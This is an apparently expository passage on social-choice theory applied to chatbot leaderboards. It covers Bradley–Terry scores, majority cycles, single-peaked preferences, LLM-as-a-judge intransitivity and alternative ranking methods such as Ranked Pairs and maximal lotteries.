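Bakshi and colleagues have a different explanation for the multipliers they found between related models. Their explanation goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu's example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener comparing them hears the few details that differ, so the better one wins clearly. Either recording may win or lose against a completely different piece, depending on taste.

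In terms of the Thurstone model, each vote depends on two impressions. A voter's impression of a model is the model's score plus a random swing, and the vote goes to the model that makes the better impression. If two models share most of their habits, their swings tend to go the same way, and the shared part cancels out when the voter compares them. The score gap then counts for more:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho_{ij})}}\right)$$

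Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve, $\sigma$ is the typical size of a swing, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two models' swings. If the gap is half of $\sigma$ and the swings are independent, the better model wins 64% of the time. If the correlation is instead 0.47, which corresponds to the multiplier for versions in the 2024 log, it wins 69% of the time.

The shared part could come from differences between voters rather than from a single vote. Suppose A and B are versions of one model and C is an unrelated model. Each voter prefers A to B 70% of the time, but half the voters like the house style of the lab that made A and B, and half dislike it.

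| Pair | Voters who love the style | Voters who dislike it | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A over C | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| B over C | 93% | 3% | 48% |

Based on the results against C, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats B only 54% of the time. The majorities still clearly rank A first, then C, then B. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena's data can't distinguish this cause from similarity within a single vote.

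A third possible cause is that related models may be strong on the same prompts. To study this, the team had four language models judge answers from eight chatbots to 200 Arena prompts. Win rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.35 between versions of the same model and 0.09 between unrelated models. The team also added a near-copy of one answer to a choice between two. Pooled over prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, as Debreu's example predicts. Within prompts, the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.03 on the log-odds scale, and its interval included zero. This suggests that part of the pooled effect comes from shared strengths on particular prompts.

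The text of the answers gives some support to the similarity explanation. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of extra similarity in wording raised the multiplier by 12%, and once the fit included wording, the family labels added almost nothing. Similarity of meaning mattered less. In a smaller set of 2024 votes, formatting was the best predictor, and the family labels still helped. Human ratings from PRISM are also consistent with shared swings. After allowing for each model's average, the ratings of two versions of a model shown on the same screen had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, but the 0.50 comes from only two pairs of versions.

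### Why a multiplier can't create a cycle

Leaving out Xing's default leanings, the attention and similarity accounts use the same formula:

$$\ell_{ij} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j), \qquad k_{ij} > 0$$

As with the family effect on Arena, a positive multiplier never changes the sign of a score gap, so the majorities follow the order of the scores and can't form a cycle.

Conversely, Xing proves that if the majorities agree with the order of some set of scores, suitable multipliers reproduce every win rate exactly. Attention without default leanings can therefore explain any votes that have no cycle, but no others. If default leanings can differ freely from pair to pair, the formula fits any votes, whichever scores an analyst starts from, so no votes could count against it.

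A cycle therefore requires some added bias. The simplest kind is specific to each pair. Suppose three answers are equally good, voters choose the answer on the left 55% of the time, and the site always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with 55% of the vote. Choosing the sides at random removes the cycle.

A bias that belongs to each answer can also cause a cycle or a misfit if attention is unequal. In the next example, surface appeal fully affects every vote, but voters notice the difference in value only to the extent that they pay attention.

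| Answer | Value after careful reading | Surface appeal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

Let the multiplier on value be 2 when voters compare A with B or B with C, and 0.5 when they compare A with C. The log-odds are then:

- A over B: 2 × 1 − 1 = 1
- B over C: 2 × 1 − 1 = 1
- A over C: 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. The cycle arises because the weight on one feature, the answer's appeal, changes from pair to pair, as in Tversky's rule. If the weight were the same for every pair, each answer's appeal would add a fixed amount to its score, and there would be no cycle.

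Limited attention can still lead to cycles in recorded votes. If voters completely miss the difference between A and C, the multiplier for that pair is zero and the population splits evenly. If A also clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, about half of all samples contain a cycle, as in the earlier example of a tied pair. A small multiplier has a similar effect until there are enough votes. Xing shows that the number of votes needed to identify the better answer grows with the inverse square of the multiplier, so halving the multiplier roughly quadruples the votes needed.

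### Opposite predictions for near-copies

The two accounts differ in which pairs should have a large multiplier. If near-copies are hard to tell apart, the limited-attention account predicts a small multiplier and votes close to 50–50, while the similarity account predicts a large multiplier. Arena's votes fit the similarity account better, since decisive votes between versions were more lopsided than the versions' scores implied.

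Ties weaken this evidence somewhat. A voter who misses the difference between two versions can press "tie", so the decisive votes come from people who noticed it. That selection could raise the multiplier even if attention were the real cause. But the multiplier for versions stays above 1 even when ties count as half wins, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

Xing's formula also doesn't specify which pairs are hard to tell apart. Two versions of a model often format their answers the same way, which could make the remaining differences easier to spot. The Arena result is therefore evidence against the assumption that near-copies are hard to compare, rather than against limited attention in general.

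Evidence on individual answers supports similarity as an explanation less clearly. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 177,467 comparisons from OpenAI's summarization feedback, which includes many pairs of summaries from the same model. Those pairs had a multiplier of 1.17 overall, but only 1.02 in the training data and 1.08 in the validation data when the team fitted the two sets separately. Labelers were also less decisive when two summaries were closer in meaning, as an explanation based on attention predicts. The team considers the test inconclusive.

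A site could separate the two accounts better with an experiment than by collecting more votes of the same kind. It could highlight the differences between two answers for a random half of its voters. If attention is the cause, results that were near 50–50 because the differences were hard to notice should become more lopsided, while highlighting should matter much less if the cause is voters' existing tastes.

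### Inconsistent verdicts from language-model judges

Developers often use a language model as the judge instead of human voters. A researcher can have the model compare every pair as many times as they like, so studies of these judges have measured a single judge's inconsistency in more detail than studies of people's votes on chatbots have.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared four groups of three chatbots on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. They asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two answers followed each instruction better. They asked each question twice with the answers in each order and averaged the probabilities.

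The rate of non-transitive verdicts depends heavily on how the paper treats close calls. Its main analysis counts a probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and treats a group as non-transitive if, for example, A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. That isn't a cycle, and it can easily happen when two differences small enough to count as ties add up to one that counts as a win. The paper also reports the rates without the tie band, in which case nearly every pair has a winner.

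| Judge | With near-ties | Without near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.4% | 0.25% to 2.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | 0.25% to 2.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks almost as inconsistent as a random judge in the main analysis, mostly because it tended to choose outputs by their position. Averaging over the two presentation orders gave probabilities near 50%, which the analysis counts as ties.

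The order of the answers also affects GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. It compared three chatbots of similar quality on 805 instructions. For 217 of them, its verdicts on all three pairs were the same in both orders, and one of these instructions produced a cycle. For the other 588, order changed at least one verdict, and these produced 22 cycles. These counts don't show that order caused the 22 cycles, because a judge is most likely to change its verdict with the order when the answers are close, and close answers produce more cycles anyway.

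Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning is also non-transitive in itself. In this setup, their evidence is the single cycle among the 217 instructions. Other prompts produced more non-transitive cases. When the judge reasoned step by step, used a checklist and could declare ties, there were ten among the 181 instructions where the order of the answers didn't change its verdicts.

When the researchers averaged the verdicts and pooled them over instructions, no cycle remained among the 20 chatbots. When they kept just one verdict per comparison, in a random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. A judge's inconsistencies on single answers therefore need not cause cycles between models, and a model-level cycle can come from too few verdicts.

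In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small language models compare pairs of people in need of housing and pairs of emergency patients. The rate of three-way cycles stayed about the same as the team included more people. The paper contrasts this with a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, in which the rate falls towards zero. But the flat rate is not evidence against Bradley–Terry, because the team varied the number of people by drawing random subsets, and a random subset has the same expected cycle rate as the full set, whatever process produced the judgments.

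Among the judges compared, the Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. The Qwen model had the most on three of them, yet its final rankings were the most repeatable on all four. A stable ranking therefore does not show that the judgments behind it are consistent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a language model's cycles arise because the model contains several consistent rankings, much like a group of voters. They had seven models compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life, showing every pair in both orders and with four wordings. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

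They first tested whether one list of scores with independent noise could explain the choices, and rejected this for nearly every model and task. They then fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry lists, in which each choice comes from one list picked at random. The effective number of lists ranged from 1 to 4.9. It was 2.6 for human answers to the moral dilemmas, which is consistent with voters having different rankings, though judging moral dilemmas is very different from judging chatbot answers.

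The mixture is a plausible explanation, but the results don't rule out others. Chawla and colleagues name two other possible causes: comparison on several features and correlated noise. Their test looks for violations of the strong condition, but a single list of scores with correlated noise can also violate it, as the family effect on Arena shows. The fit also used only one list for Gemma 3 12B on jokes, populations and half-lives, so any misfit there must have another cause. For Qwen 2.5 14B, it used about 4.5 lists on half-lives. Questions about half-lives have right answers, so these lists may reflect patchy knowledge more than several sets of values.

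These studies count contradictions in one language model's repeated outputs. They don't measure human majorities, which can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Position effects and prompt wording may also affect a language model much more or much less than they affect a person.

A language model can agree with the human majority on most pairs and still produce a cycle that the human majorities don't. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. If the model agrees on the first two pairs but prefers C to A, its verdicts form a cycle. Conversely, if the human majorities form a cycle, a judge whose verdicts contain no cycles must disagree with at least one of those majorities.

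## What a majority cycle implies about a single ordering axis

A majority cycle can show that voters don't judge chatbots along one dimension, but whether it does depends on what "one dimension" means and who cast the votes. Even when it does, a narrow cycle shows only that a few voters don't judge along a single dimension.

### Two kinds of axis

One kind of axis is a common quality scale, where everyone prefers higher-quality answers and voters disagree only because they sometimes misjudge quality. Bradley–Terry and the other score-difference models describe this kind of axis. Under these models, a majority always prefers the higher-scoring answer, so a real cycle in the population rules out a common quality scale.

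The other kind is a line on which people have different favourite points, such as answer length, where some people like short answers and others like long ones. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options fit on one line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Voters can disagree about which option is best, but the same ordering of options along the line has to work for all of them.

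The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948. According to Vlek's lecture slides, *Duncan Black*, his examples included numerical quantities such as the school-leaving age. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) point out in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that we would be surprised if a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% ranked 70% second and 40% third. Length, formality and caution seem plausible axes of this kind for chatbot answers, though nobody has shown that votes on Arena follow one.

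Voters on such a line can break the Bradley–Terry model badly without producing a cycle. Suppose three answers differ only in length, and voters rank them like this:

- 40% prefer short, then medium, then long.
- 40% prefer medium, then long, then short.
- 20% prefer long, then medium, then short.

| Pair | Win rate in the votes | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Medium over long | 80% | 70% |
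| Long over short | 60% | 50% |
| Medium over short | 60% | 70% |

The majorities give the order medium, long, short. Additivity would require medium to beat short 86% of the time, but it wins only 60%. With equal votes on each pair, Bradley–Terry gives the long and short answers the same score, because each wins 80 of every 200 votes. The ranking therefore doesn't show the 60% majority for long over short. All these people judge a single feature, but one score per answer can't represent their preferences for different amounts of it.

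Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, consider intransitive preferences likely, though not certain, when a test detects a misfit. The likelihood depends on the voters. The cyclic share in the length example is 28%, but single-peaked voters can't produce a cycle, however large the misfit.

### Why single-peaked voters cannot produce a cycle

If the short, medium and long answers lie on a line in that order, no single-peaked voter ranks the medium answer last, because a voter who did so would prefer both ends to the middle.

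Suppose there were a cycle in which long beats short, short beats medium and medium beats long. Then more than half of the voters prefer long to short, and more than half prefer short to medium. These two majorities must share at least one voter. That voter prefers long to short and short to medium, and so ranks medium last, which no single-peaked voter does.

A cycle in the other direction is impossible for the same reason. If short beats long and long beats medium, some voter prefers short to long and long to medium, which again puts medium last. So there can be no cycle of three. If no pairs are tied, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too.

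Black's theorem also identifies the winner. If an odd number of voters are ordered by their favourite points, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Against any option to its left, it gets the votes of the median voter and everyone to the right, which is more than half. The same argument works for options to its right, with the sides reversed. In the length example, the median voter likes medium answers best, so the medium answer is the Condorcet winner.

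The median voter's whole ranking needn't match the majority order, though. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four options on a line, A to D, and three voters who rank them A > B > C > D, B > C > D > A and C > B > A > D. The majority order is B > C > A > D, which doesn't match any of the three voters' rankings.

With an even number of voters, ties can occur. If two people rank medium, short, long and two rank long, medium, short, everyone prefers medium to short, but long ties with both. These results don't fit any ranking, even one that allows ties, but they don't form a cycle either.

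The same overlap argument shows that if voters with consistent rankings produce a majority cycle, no line makes all of them single-peaked. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The first two majorities share a voter who ranks A > B > C, the last two share one who ranks B > C > A, and the first and last share one who ranks C > A > B. Each option is therefore last for at least one voter. Whichever option goes in the middle of the line, someone ranks it last, which single-peaked preferences don't allow.

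A majority cycle can occur even when the options differ in only one feature, such as length. Someone might want either a one-line reply or a full explanation, find anything in between useless, and so rank the medium answer last. A cycle among consistent voters is evidence about the shape of their preferences, but they may or may not care about a second feature.

An analyst could also put the voters on a line instead of the options, perhaps from least to most technical. Suppose that for every pair of models, the preferred model changes at most once along this line. Economists call such preferences *single-crossing*. For any pair, the median voter then agrees with everyone on at least one side, so the majority ranks the models as the median voter does. A cycle among consistent voters therefore rules out this kind of line too.

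### Sen's more general condition

Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary to prevent cycles. Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, proved that a more general condition, *value restriction*, is enough. It requires every group of three options to include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last.

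Sen's condition is that, among any three options, there is one that no voter ranks last, one that no voter ranks first, or one that no voter ranks second. Single-peaked voters meet it because none of them ranks the middle option last. *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) shows how the other two cases generalise other known conditions. If all voters want a polluting factory as far away as possible, a site between two others is nobody's first choice. If everyone either loves or hates an answer written in heavy slang, nobody ranks it second.

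Value restriction prevents majority cycles by excluding rankings they require. The cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires at least one voter with each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The opposite cycle requires the other three rankings. If one of the options never takes a particular place, at least one ranking from each set is missing, so neither cycle can occur.

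Elkind and colleagues also explain in what sense Sen's condition, value restriction, is the most general one. With an odd number of voters, any rule that specifies only which rankings voters may hold, and prevents cycles however many voters hold each ranking, guarantees value restriction. Value restriction is still severe, allowing at most 45 of the 720 possible rankings of six options, compared with 32 for a single line.

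Any large group of Arena users probably includes people with all six rankings of three similar chatbots, so value restriction almost certainly fails there. This doesn't guarantee a cycle, because the majorities also depend on how many people hold each ranking. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, observe that voters with the rankings A > B > C and C > B > A cancel each other out on every pair. Only the surplus of each ranking over its opposite affects the majorities. There is a cycle if the three surpluses belong to the rankings of one cyclic set and each is less than half of the total surplus.

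The votes in the 60/60/52 example came close to a cycle. In that example, 52% of voters ranked A > B > C and 32% ranked the reverse, C > B > A, so A > B > C had a surplus of 20 points. B > C > A and C > A > B each had a surplus of 8. A cycle requires surpluses for exactly these three rankings, but the majorities followed A > B > C because its surplus was more than half of the total of 36.

Feld and Grofman use this cancelling to explain why a slight shared preference prevents most cycles in a large population that otherwise ranks at random, a result similar to List's. Elsholtz and List doubt that there is an appealing condition more general than Sen's, because the exact condition depends on how many voters hold each ranking.

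### How many voters a cycle puts off the line

A cycle shows that no single line fits every voter, and the size of its majorities sets a minimum for how many voters depart from any line. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with at least 52% of voters. The shares preferring A to B and B to C add up to at least 104%, so at least 4% of voters hold both preferences and rank C last. The same calculation for the other two pairs of majorities shows that at least 4% rank A last and at least 4% rank B last.

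In general, if the narrowest majority leads by a share $d$ of the voters, every win rate in the cycle is at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{d}{2}$, and

$$\text{share ranking C last} \;\ge\; p_{AB} + p_{BC} - 1 \;\ge\; d$$

The same holds for A and B, so each of the three options is ranked last by at least a share $d$ of voters. Whichever option an analyst puts in the middle of the line, at least that share of voters have rankings that don't fit the line.

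A population can sit exactly at this minimum. Suppose A, B and C are short, medium and long answers, and voters rank them like this:

| Ranking | Share of voters | Fits the line short–medium–long? |
|---|---|---|
| Short > medium > long | 48% | yes |
| Long > medium > short | 44% | yes |
| Medium > long > short | 4% | yes |
| Long > short > medium | 4% | no |

Short outputs beat medium ones, medium beat long, and long beat short, each with 52% of the votes. This cycle is real, and more votes would confirm it, but 96% of the voters fit on a single axis. Feld and Grofman give a more extreme example, in which one voter ranks C > A > B and the rest split evenly between A > B > C and B > C > A. The majorities cycle however many voters there are, even though only one voter doesn't fit on the axis.

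The actual share of voters off the best line can be far above the minimum. The same three majorities of 52% also arise if 18.7% of voters hold each of the three rankings in one cyclic set and 14.7% hold each of the other three. Each option is then ranked last by a third of voters, so even the best line fails to fit a third of them, as it would if everyone ranked at random. The best line can't do worse than that, because the three last-place shares add up to 100% and the smallest is therefore at most a third. A 52% cycle is compatible with anything from 4% to 33% of voters off the best line, and the win rates can't narrow this range, but asking the same people to rank all three options would.

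If the majorities are unequal, the two smallest determine the minimum. Add them together and subtract 100%:

| Two smallest majorities | Smallest possible share off the best line |
|---|---|
| 51% and 51% | 2% |
| 52% and 52% | 4% |
| 52% and 60% | 12% |
| 60% and 60% | 20% |
| 66.7% and 66.7% | 33.3% |

Gharat and colleagues found an image-generation cycle in Arena votes, with majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. Even if those win rates were exact and every voter had a consistent ranking, the cycle would show only that at least 3% of voters had rankings that did not fit a single line.

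In TASTE, five designers judged each set of images, and at least two majorities in every cycle were 3–2. So for the three images in any cycle, the five designers can't all have been judging along one line, but four of them could have been, which puts the minimum share who weren't at 20%.

An analyst also can't be sure that the true majorities are as large as the recorded ones. With 6,000 votes on each pair, a recorded majority of 52% is reasonably strong evidence that the true majority is at least 50.9%. Using that figure for the two smallest majorities cuts the minimum from 4% to about 2%.

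Narrow cycles can therefore occur in a population that is nearly one-dimensional. The leading models on Arena split their votes almost evenly, so a confirmed cycle among them would probably be narrow. A cycle of 60% majorities would be much stronger evidence against a single axis, if the assumptions behind the calculation held.

### Whether the argument applies to Arena votes

The calculation assumes that the same population judged all three pairs, that each voter has a consistent ranking of all three options, and that nobody is indifferent between any two of them. Arena's votes don't clearly meet any of these conditions.

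An Arena voter sees two answers to a prompt they wrote and never ranks all three models. An analyst can still treat each pairing of a voter and a prompt as one case and imagine how the voter would have ranked all three models' answers. If Arena assigned pairs to cases at random and each voter would have ranked the answers consistently, a 52% cycle would mean that each model would have come last in at least 4% of cases. This is a share of cases, not people, and it isn't evidence that any one person's taste is two-dimensional, because the same person may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to another.

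Arena's pairings also depend on which models were on the site at the time, so the three pairs may have been compared on different mixes of cases. This difference alone can produce a cycle, as the earlier example with coding and writing prompts showed, and the minimum then doesn't hold.

**A model has no fixed place on the line.** Suppose every voter prefers medium-length answers and always chooses the one closest to that length. On a third of prompts, model A gets the length right, B writes slightly too much and C writes far too much. On another third, B is right, C is slightly too long and A is far too long. On the rest, C is right, A is slightly too long and B is far too long. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of the pooled votes, as in the earlier mix of coding, writing and mathematics prompts. This cycle occurs even though every voter uses the same line and has the same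 favourite point on it.

Feld and Grofman make a similar point about politics. If several groups each judge by a different axis, their combined preferences may be inconsistent even though each group's preferences are consistent. In Arena's pooled votes, each prompt could have its own axis, so a cycle between models shows very little about whether preferences on any one prompt lie along a single axis.

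**Voters call ties.** Indifference can produce a cycle even when nobody ranks the middle option below both of the others. Suppose nine people judge a short, a medium and a long answer:

- Four want a short answer and find the other two equally bad.
- Three prefer medium, then long, then short.
- Two want a long answer and find the other two equally bad.

Short beats medium by 4–3, medium beats long by 3–2, and long beats short by 5–4. All nine people have a favourite length, and none prefers an answer because it is further from that length. Six of them have no preference between answers that are too far from their favourite. The strict definition of single-peakedness excludes these six, but most readers would probably still say that all nine judge answers along a single axis.

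In this example 22% of the judgments are ties, compared with 31% of the battles in the data Xing used. A cycle in Arena's decisive votes could therefore come from voters with a limited tolerance rather than from a second dimension.

TASTE comes closer to meeting the conditions because the same five designers judged every pair of images for a prompt. Its rankings are also consistent, although the team got them by fitting a model to each designer's choices. So for each of the 84 prompts with a cycle, there is no line on which all five fitted rankings are single-peaked.

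### Consistent majorities without a single axis

The absence of a cycle doesn't prove that voters share an axis, as the earlier example of two factions of designers showed. Win rates can sometimes rule out a single line even when the majorities are consistent, because single-peaked voters with strict rankings always satisfy the moderate condition. On a line from short to long, no such voter ranks medium last, so medium can't come last in the majority order. Suppose the majority order is medium, long, short. Anyone who prefers long to short must also prefer medium to short, so medium beats short by at least as much as long does. A similar argument covers the orders that start at one end of the line. The 60/60/52 example fails the moderate condition, so such voters could not have produced those votes, even though the votes contain no cycle.

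With more than three options, each group of three can fit on a line even when no single line fits them all. Take the rankings A > B > C > D and D > B > C > A. Any three of these options fit on a line, because two voters can rank at most two of the three last. But no line fits all four, because A and D would have to be at the ends, and then the first ranking fits only if B is next to A, while the second fits only if B is next to D. Elsholtz and List note that a separate line for each group of three is enough to avoid cycles. So finding no cycles among Arena's 427 models wouldn't show that the models share a single line.

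A Condorcet winner is even weaker evidence of a single axis. Suppose a neutral answer sits at a fork with three branches, for jokes, jargon and warnings. People prefer different branches, but everyone ranks the neutral answer first or second. Elkind and colleagues report a theorem by Demange that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences on such a tree always have a Condorcet winner. The answers on the branches can still form a cycle below the winner. Three of the five Arena tables that Gharat and colleagues checked have a Condorcet winner with a cycle or possible cycle beneath it. That pattern is compatible with a forked line, though chance could also have produced it.

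### Majorities in two dimensions

Majorities can also be consistent when voters' tastes vary in two dimensions. Suppose voters care about length and formality, and always prefer the answer nearest to their favourite point. Each point is a pair (length, formality), where negative values mean short or casual and positive values mean long or formal. Answer A is at (0, 2), B at (−2, −1) and C at (2, −2).

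| Voter | Favourite point | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1, likes a balance | (0, 0) | A > B > C |
| 2, likes long answers | (3, 0) | C > A > B |
| 3, likes short answers | (−3, 0) | B > A > C |
| 4, likes formal answers | (0, 3) | A > B > C |
| 5, likes casual answers | (0, −3) | C > B > A |

A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all by 3–2, so there is no majority cycle. But no single line fits all five voters, because voter 5 ranks A last, voter 2 ranks B last and the other three rank C last. The rankings do satisfy Sen's condition, since nobody ranks C second.

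The majorities are also consistent for a more general reason. Voter 1 is at the centre, voter 2 is directly opposite voter 3, and voter 4 is directly opposite voter 5. When these voters compare two answers, if one voter in an opposite pair prefers the answer farther from the centre, the other prefers the nearer one. The nearer answer therefore gets at least one vote from each pair as well as voter 1's, which is at least three of the five votes. Whatever answers these five people compare, the majority order is the order of distance from the centre, so there is never a cycle.

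Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with more than one dimension, a point that no other point can beat usually requires this kind of balance. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends his result to a continuous spread of voters. For any range of directions from the unbeaten point, the share of voters who want to move in those directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite directions.

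Small changes in voters' preferences can let another answer beat the centre. For example, if voter 3's favourite point moves from (−3, 0) to (−3, 1), a slightly more formal answer at (0.1, 0.4) wins 3–2, with the votes of voters 2, 3 and 4.

Without a balance there may be no winning point. Suppose three voters have favourite points at the corners of a triangle. No answer can lie on all three lines through the triangle's sides, so there is always at least one line that it isn't on. Moving the answer straight towards that line brings it closer to the favourite points of the two voters on the line, and they outvote the third. Every possible answer therefore loses to some other answer.

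Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when voters prefer whatever is nearest to their favourite point and there is no balanced centre, someone who chooses the alternatives for each majority vote can lead the voters from any point to any other, including points they all dislike. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) describes how results like this led some scholars to doubt that a science of politics was possible, while others were more optimistic.

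McKelvey's theorem allows every point in the space as an alternative, whereas a leaderboard has a fixed list of models, so the theorem doesn't predict that Arena's votes will cycle. Three particular models may or may not be positioned to produce a cycle, and the five voters above show that a majority order without a cycle is possible in two dimensions.

A cycle between three models also can't show that voters use more than two dimensions. Elkind and colleagues note that any collection of rankings of three options fits in a plane if the analyst can place the options and voters anywhere. With four options, some collections need three dimensions.

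Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found a partial replacement for Black's theorem in several dimensions. They give conditions under which no alternative can get 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite. An alternative could still beat it with 55%, so cycles with smaller majorities remain possible. Votes between Arena's leading models are much closer than 64 to 36, so the theorem wouldn't rule out a cycle among them even if its conditions held.

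When an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on a known line and a rule picks the median voter's favourite, no voter gains by lying about their own. Moulin described all the rules with this property in 1980. Without single-peakedness, the guarantee is lost. If voters may hold any ranking of three or more options, every rule that no voter can manipulate either lets one person decide or can never choose some of the options.

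## Ranking and training models when majorities may cycle

If the majorities among three models form a cycle, every ranking of the three contradicts at least one majority. Leaderboard designers can choose which majority to contradict, or they can report a group of winners instead of a strict order. In training, developers can similarly keep one reward per answer or replace the reward with a model that compares answers in pairs.

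### Why a leaderboard might keep Bradley–Terry scores

The 427 Bradley–Terry scores on Arena's text leaderboard are much easier to read than 90,951 separate majorities. The order is also fairly stable, since correcting for model families barely changed it. Statistical models that can represent cycles improved predictions of unseen Arena votes by at most about 0.02%.

Bradley–Terry scores also make good use of the data when each pair of models has few votes. Arena averages roughly 100 votes per pair, and in samples of that size, A trails B about 31% of the time even if 52% of people prefer A. A method that uses only which model leads each pair would therefore start from many wrong results, whereas Bradley–Terry uses each model's results against all its opponents.

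There is a little direct evidence that Bradley–Terry works well in practice. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) compared several ways of turning pairwise judgments of academic papers into a ranking, and plain Bradley–Terry did best overall. But the judges were language models, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

Bradley–Terry's main drawback is that it can rank one model above another that most voters prefer, even when there is no cycle, as in Xing's example. A model's rank also depends on which other models are on the list.

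### One cycle, four methods

Suppose people cast 1,000 decisive votes on each pair among four models:

| Pair | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A over B | 60% |
| B over C | 55% |
| C over A | 52% |
| A over D | 60% |
| B over D | 55% |
| C over D | 80% |

A, B and C form a majority cycle, and D loses to all three. Voters with consistent rankings could produce these results.

Bradley–Terry gives C a score of 0.28, A 0.19, B 0 and D −0.47. C ranks first because of its 80% win rate over D, even though a 55% majority prefers B to C.

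**Copeland's method**, from 1951, counts only wins and losses. *Joint Consistency* (2026) uses it to choose among candidate answers and defines a model's score as the number of opponents it beats minus the number it loses to. A, B and C each beat two models and lose to one, so they tie at 1, and D scores −3. A Copeland ranking can't separate three models in a cycle unless their results against other models differ.

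**Ranked Pairs**, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, does use the size of the majorities. It goes through the results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts C over D, A over B, A over D, B over C and B over D. It drops the last result, the 52% majority for C over A, because that would complete a cycle. The final order is A, B, C, D, which contradicts only that majority.

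**A maximal lottery** assigns each model a probability instead of ranking the models. A model drawn at random with these probabilities wins at least half the votes on average against any opponent. The lottery is the solution to a game in which two players each choose a model, and the player whose model wins more votes gets the difference. When three models form a cycle and all others lose to them, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 20 points for A over B, 10 for B over C and 4 for C over A, so C gets 20/34 (59%), A gets 10/34 (29%), B gets 4/34 (12%) and D gets 0.

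Against A, the lottery loses by 20 points when it draws B and wins by 4 when it draws C. With the probabilities above, the expected loss (12% of 20 points) equals the expected gain (59% of 4 points), so the lottery ties with A. It also ties with B and C. Always choosing A would get only 48% of the votes against C, and always choosing C would get only 45% against B.

The probabilities do not measure quality. C gets the largest share mainly because A beats B so heavily, and the lottery must include enough of C to keep A from winning. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, notes that the maximal lottery is usually unique, although exact ties can allow several.

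This table shows what happens to each result after two small changes:

| Method | Original votes | If A beats C with 51% | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | C, A, B, D | C, A, B, D | A, C, B |
| Copeland | A, B and C tie; D last | A, B, C, D | A, B and C tie |
| Ranked Pairs | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery | C 59%, A 29%, B 12% | A 100% | C 59%, A 29%, B 12% |

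In the middle column, the cycle is gone and A is the Condorcet winner. Bradley–Terry still puts C first. The other three methods choose A, but the lottery drops C's probability from 59% to zero because of a three-point change in one win rate. If the true majority for C over A is 52%, about 10% of samples of 1,000 votes would show A ahead. Most results among the leading models on Arena are this close, so a maximal lottery over them could change a lot from month to month because of sampling error alone.

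Ranked Pairs is steadier here, but its order can also change abruptly. If B's majority over C were 51% instead of 55%, it would be the smallest in the cycle, and the order would become C, A, B, D.

The last column shows a different weakness of Bradley–Terry. D loses to every other model, but including it changes whether Bradley–Terry puts A or C first. The other methods give the same answer about A, B and C with or without D.

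### Adding models to change the ranking

A developer could exploit this weakness. In the example, the maker of C could take first place by submitting D, a weak model that C beats by more than C's rivals do. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a public dataset of over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each target model, they found the existing model whose presence helped it most, then added up to ten copies of that model and its votes. This lifted one target from 19th place to 4th, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

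Some of this may already happen without any bad intent. When the team removed one model at a time, it found that 42% of the remaining models ranked at least one place higher because a single other model was present. Part of this effect is noise, since removing the same number of random votes also changes the rankings.

Lanctot and colleagues give an example in which adding copies of a model distorts Elo scores even though the majorities do not cycle. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B on the list, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time.

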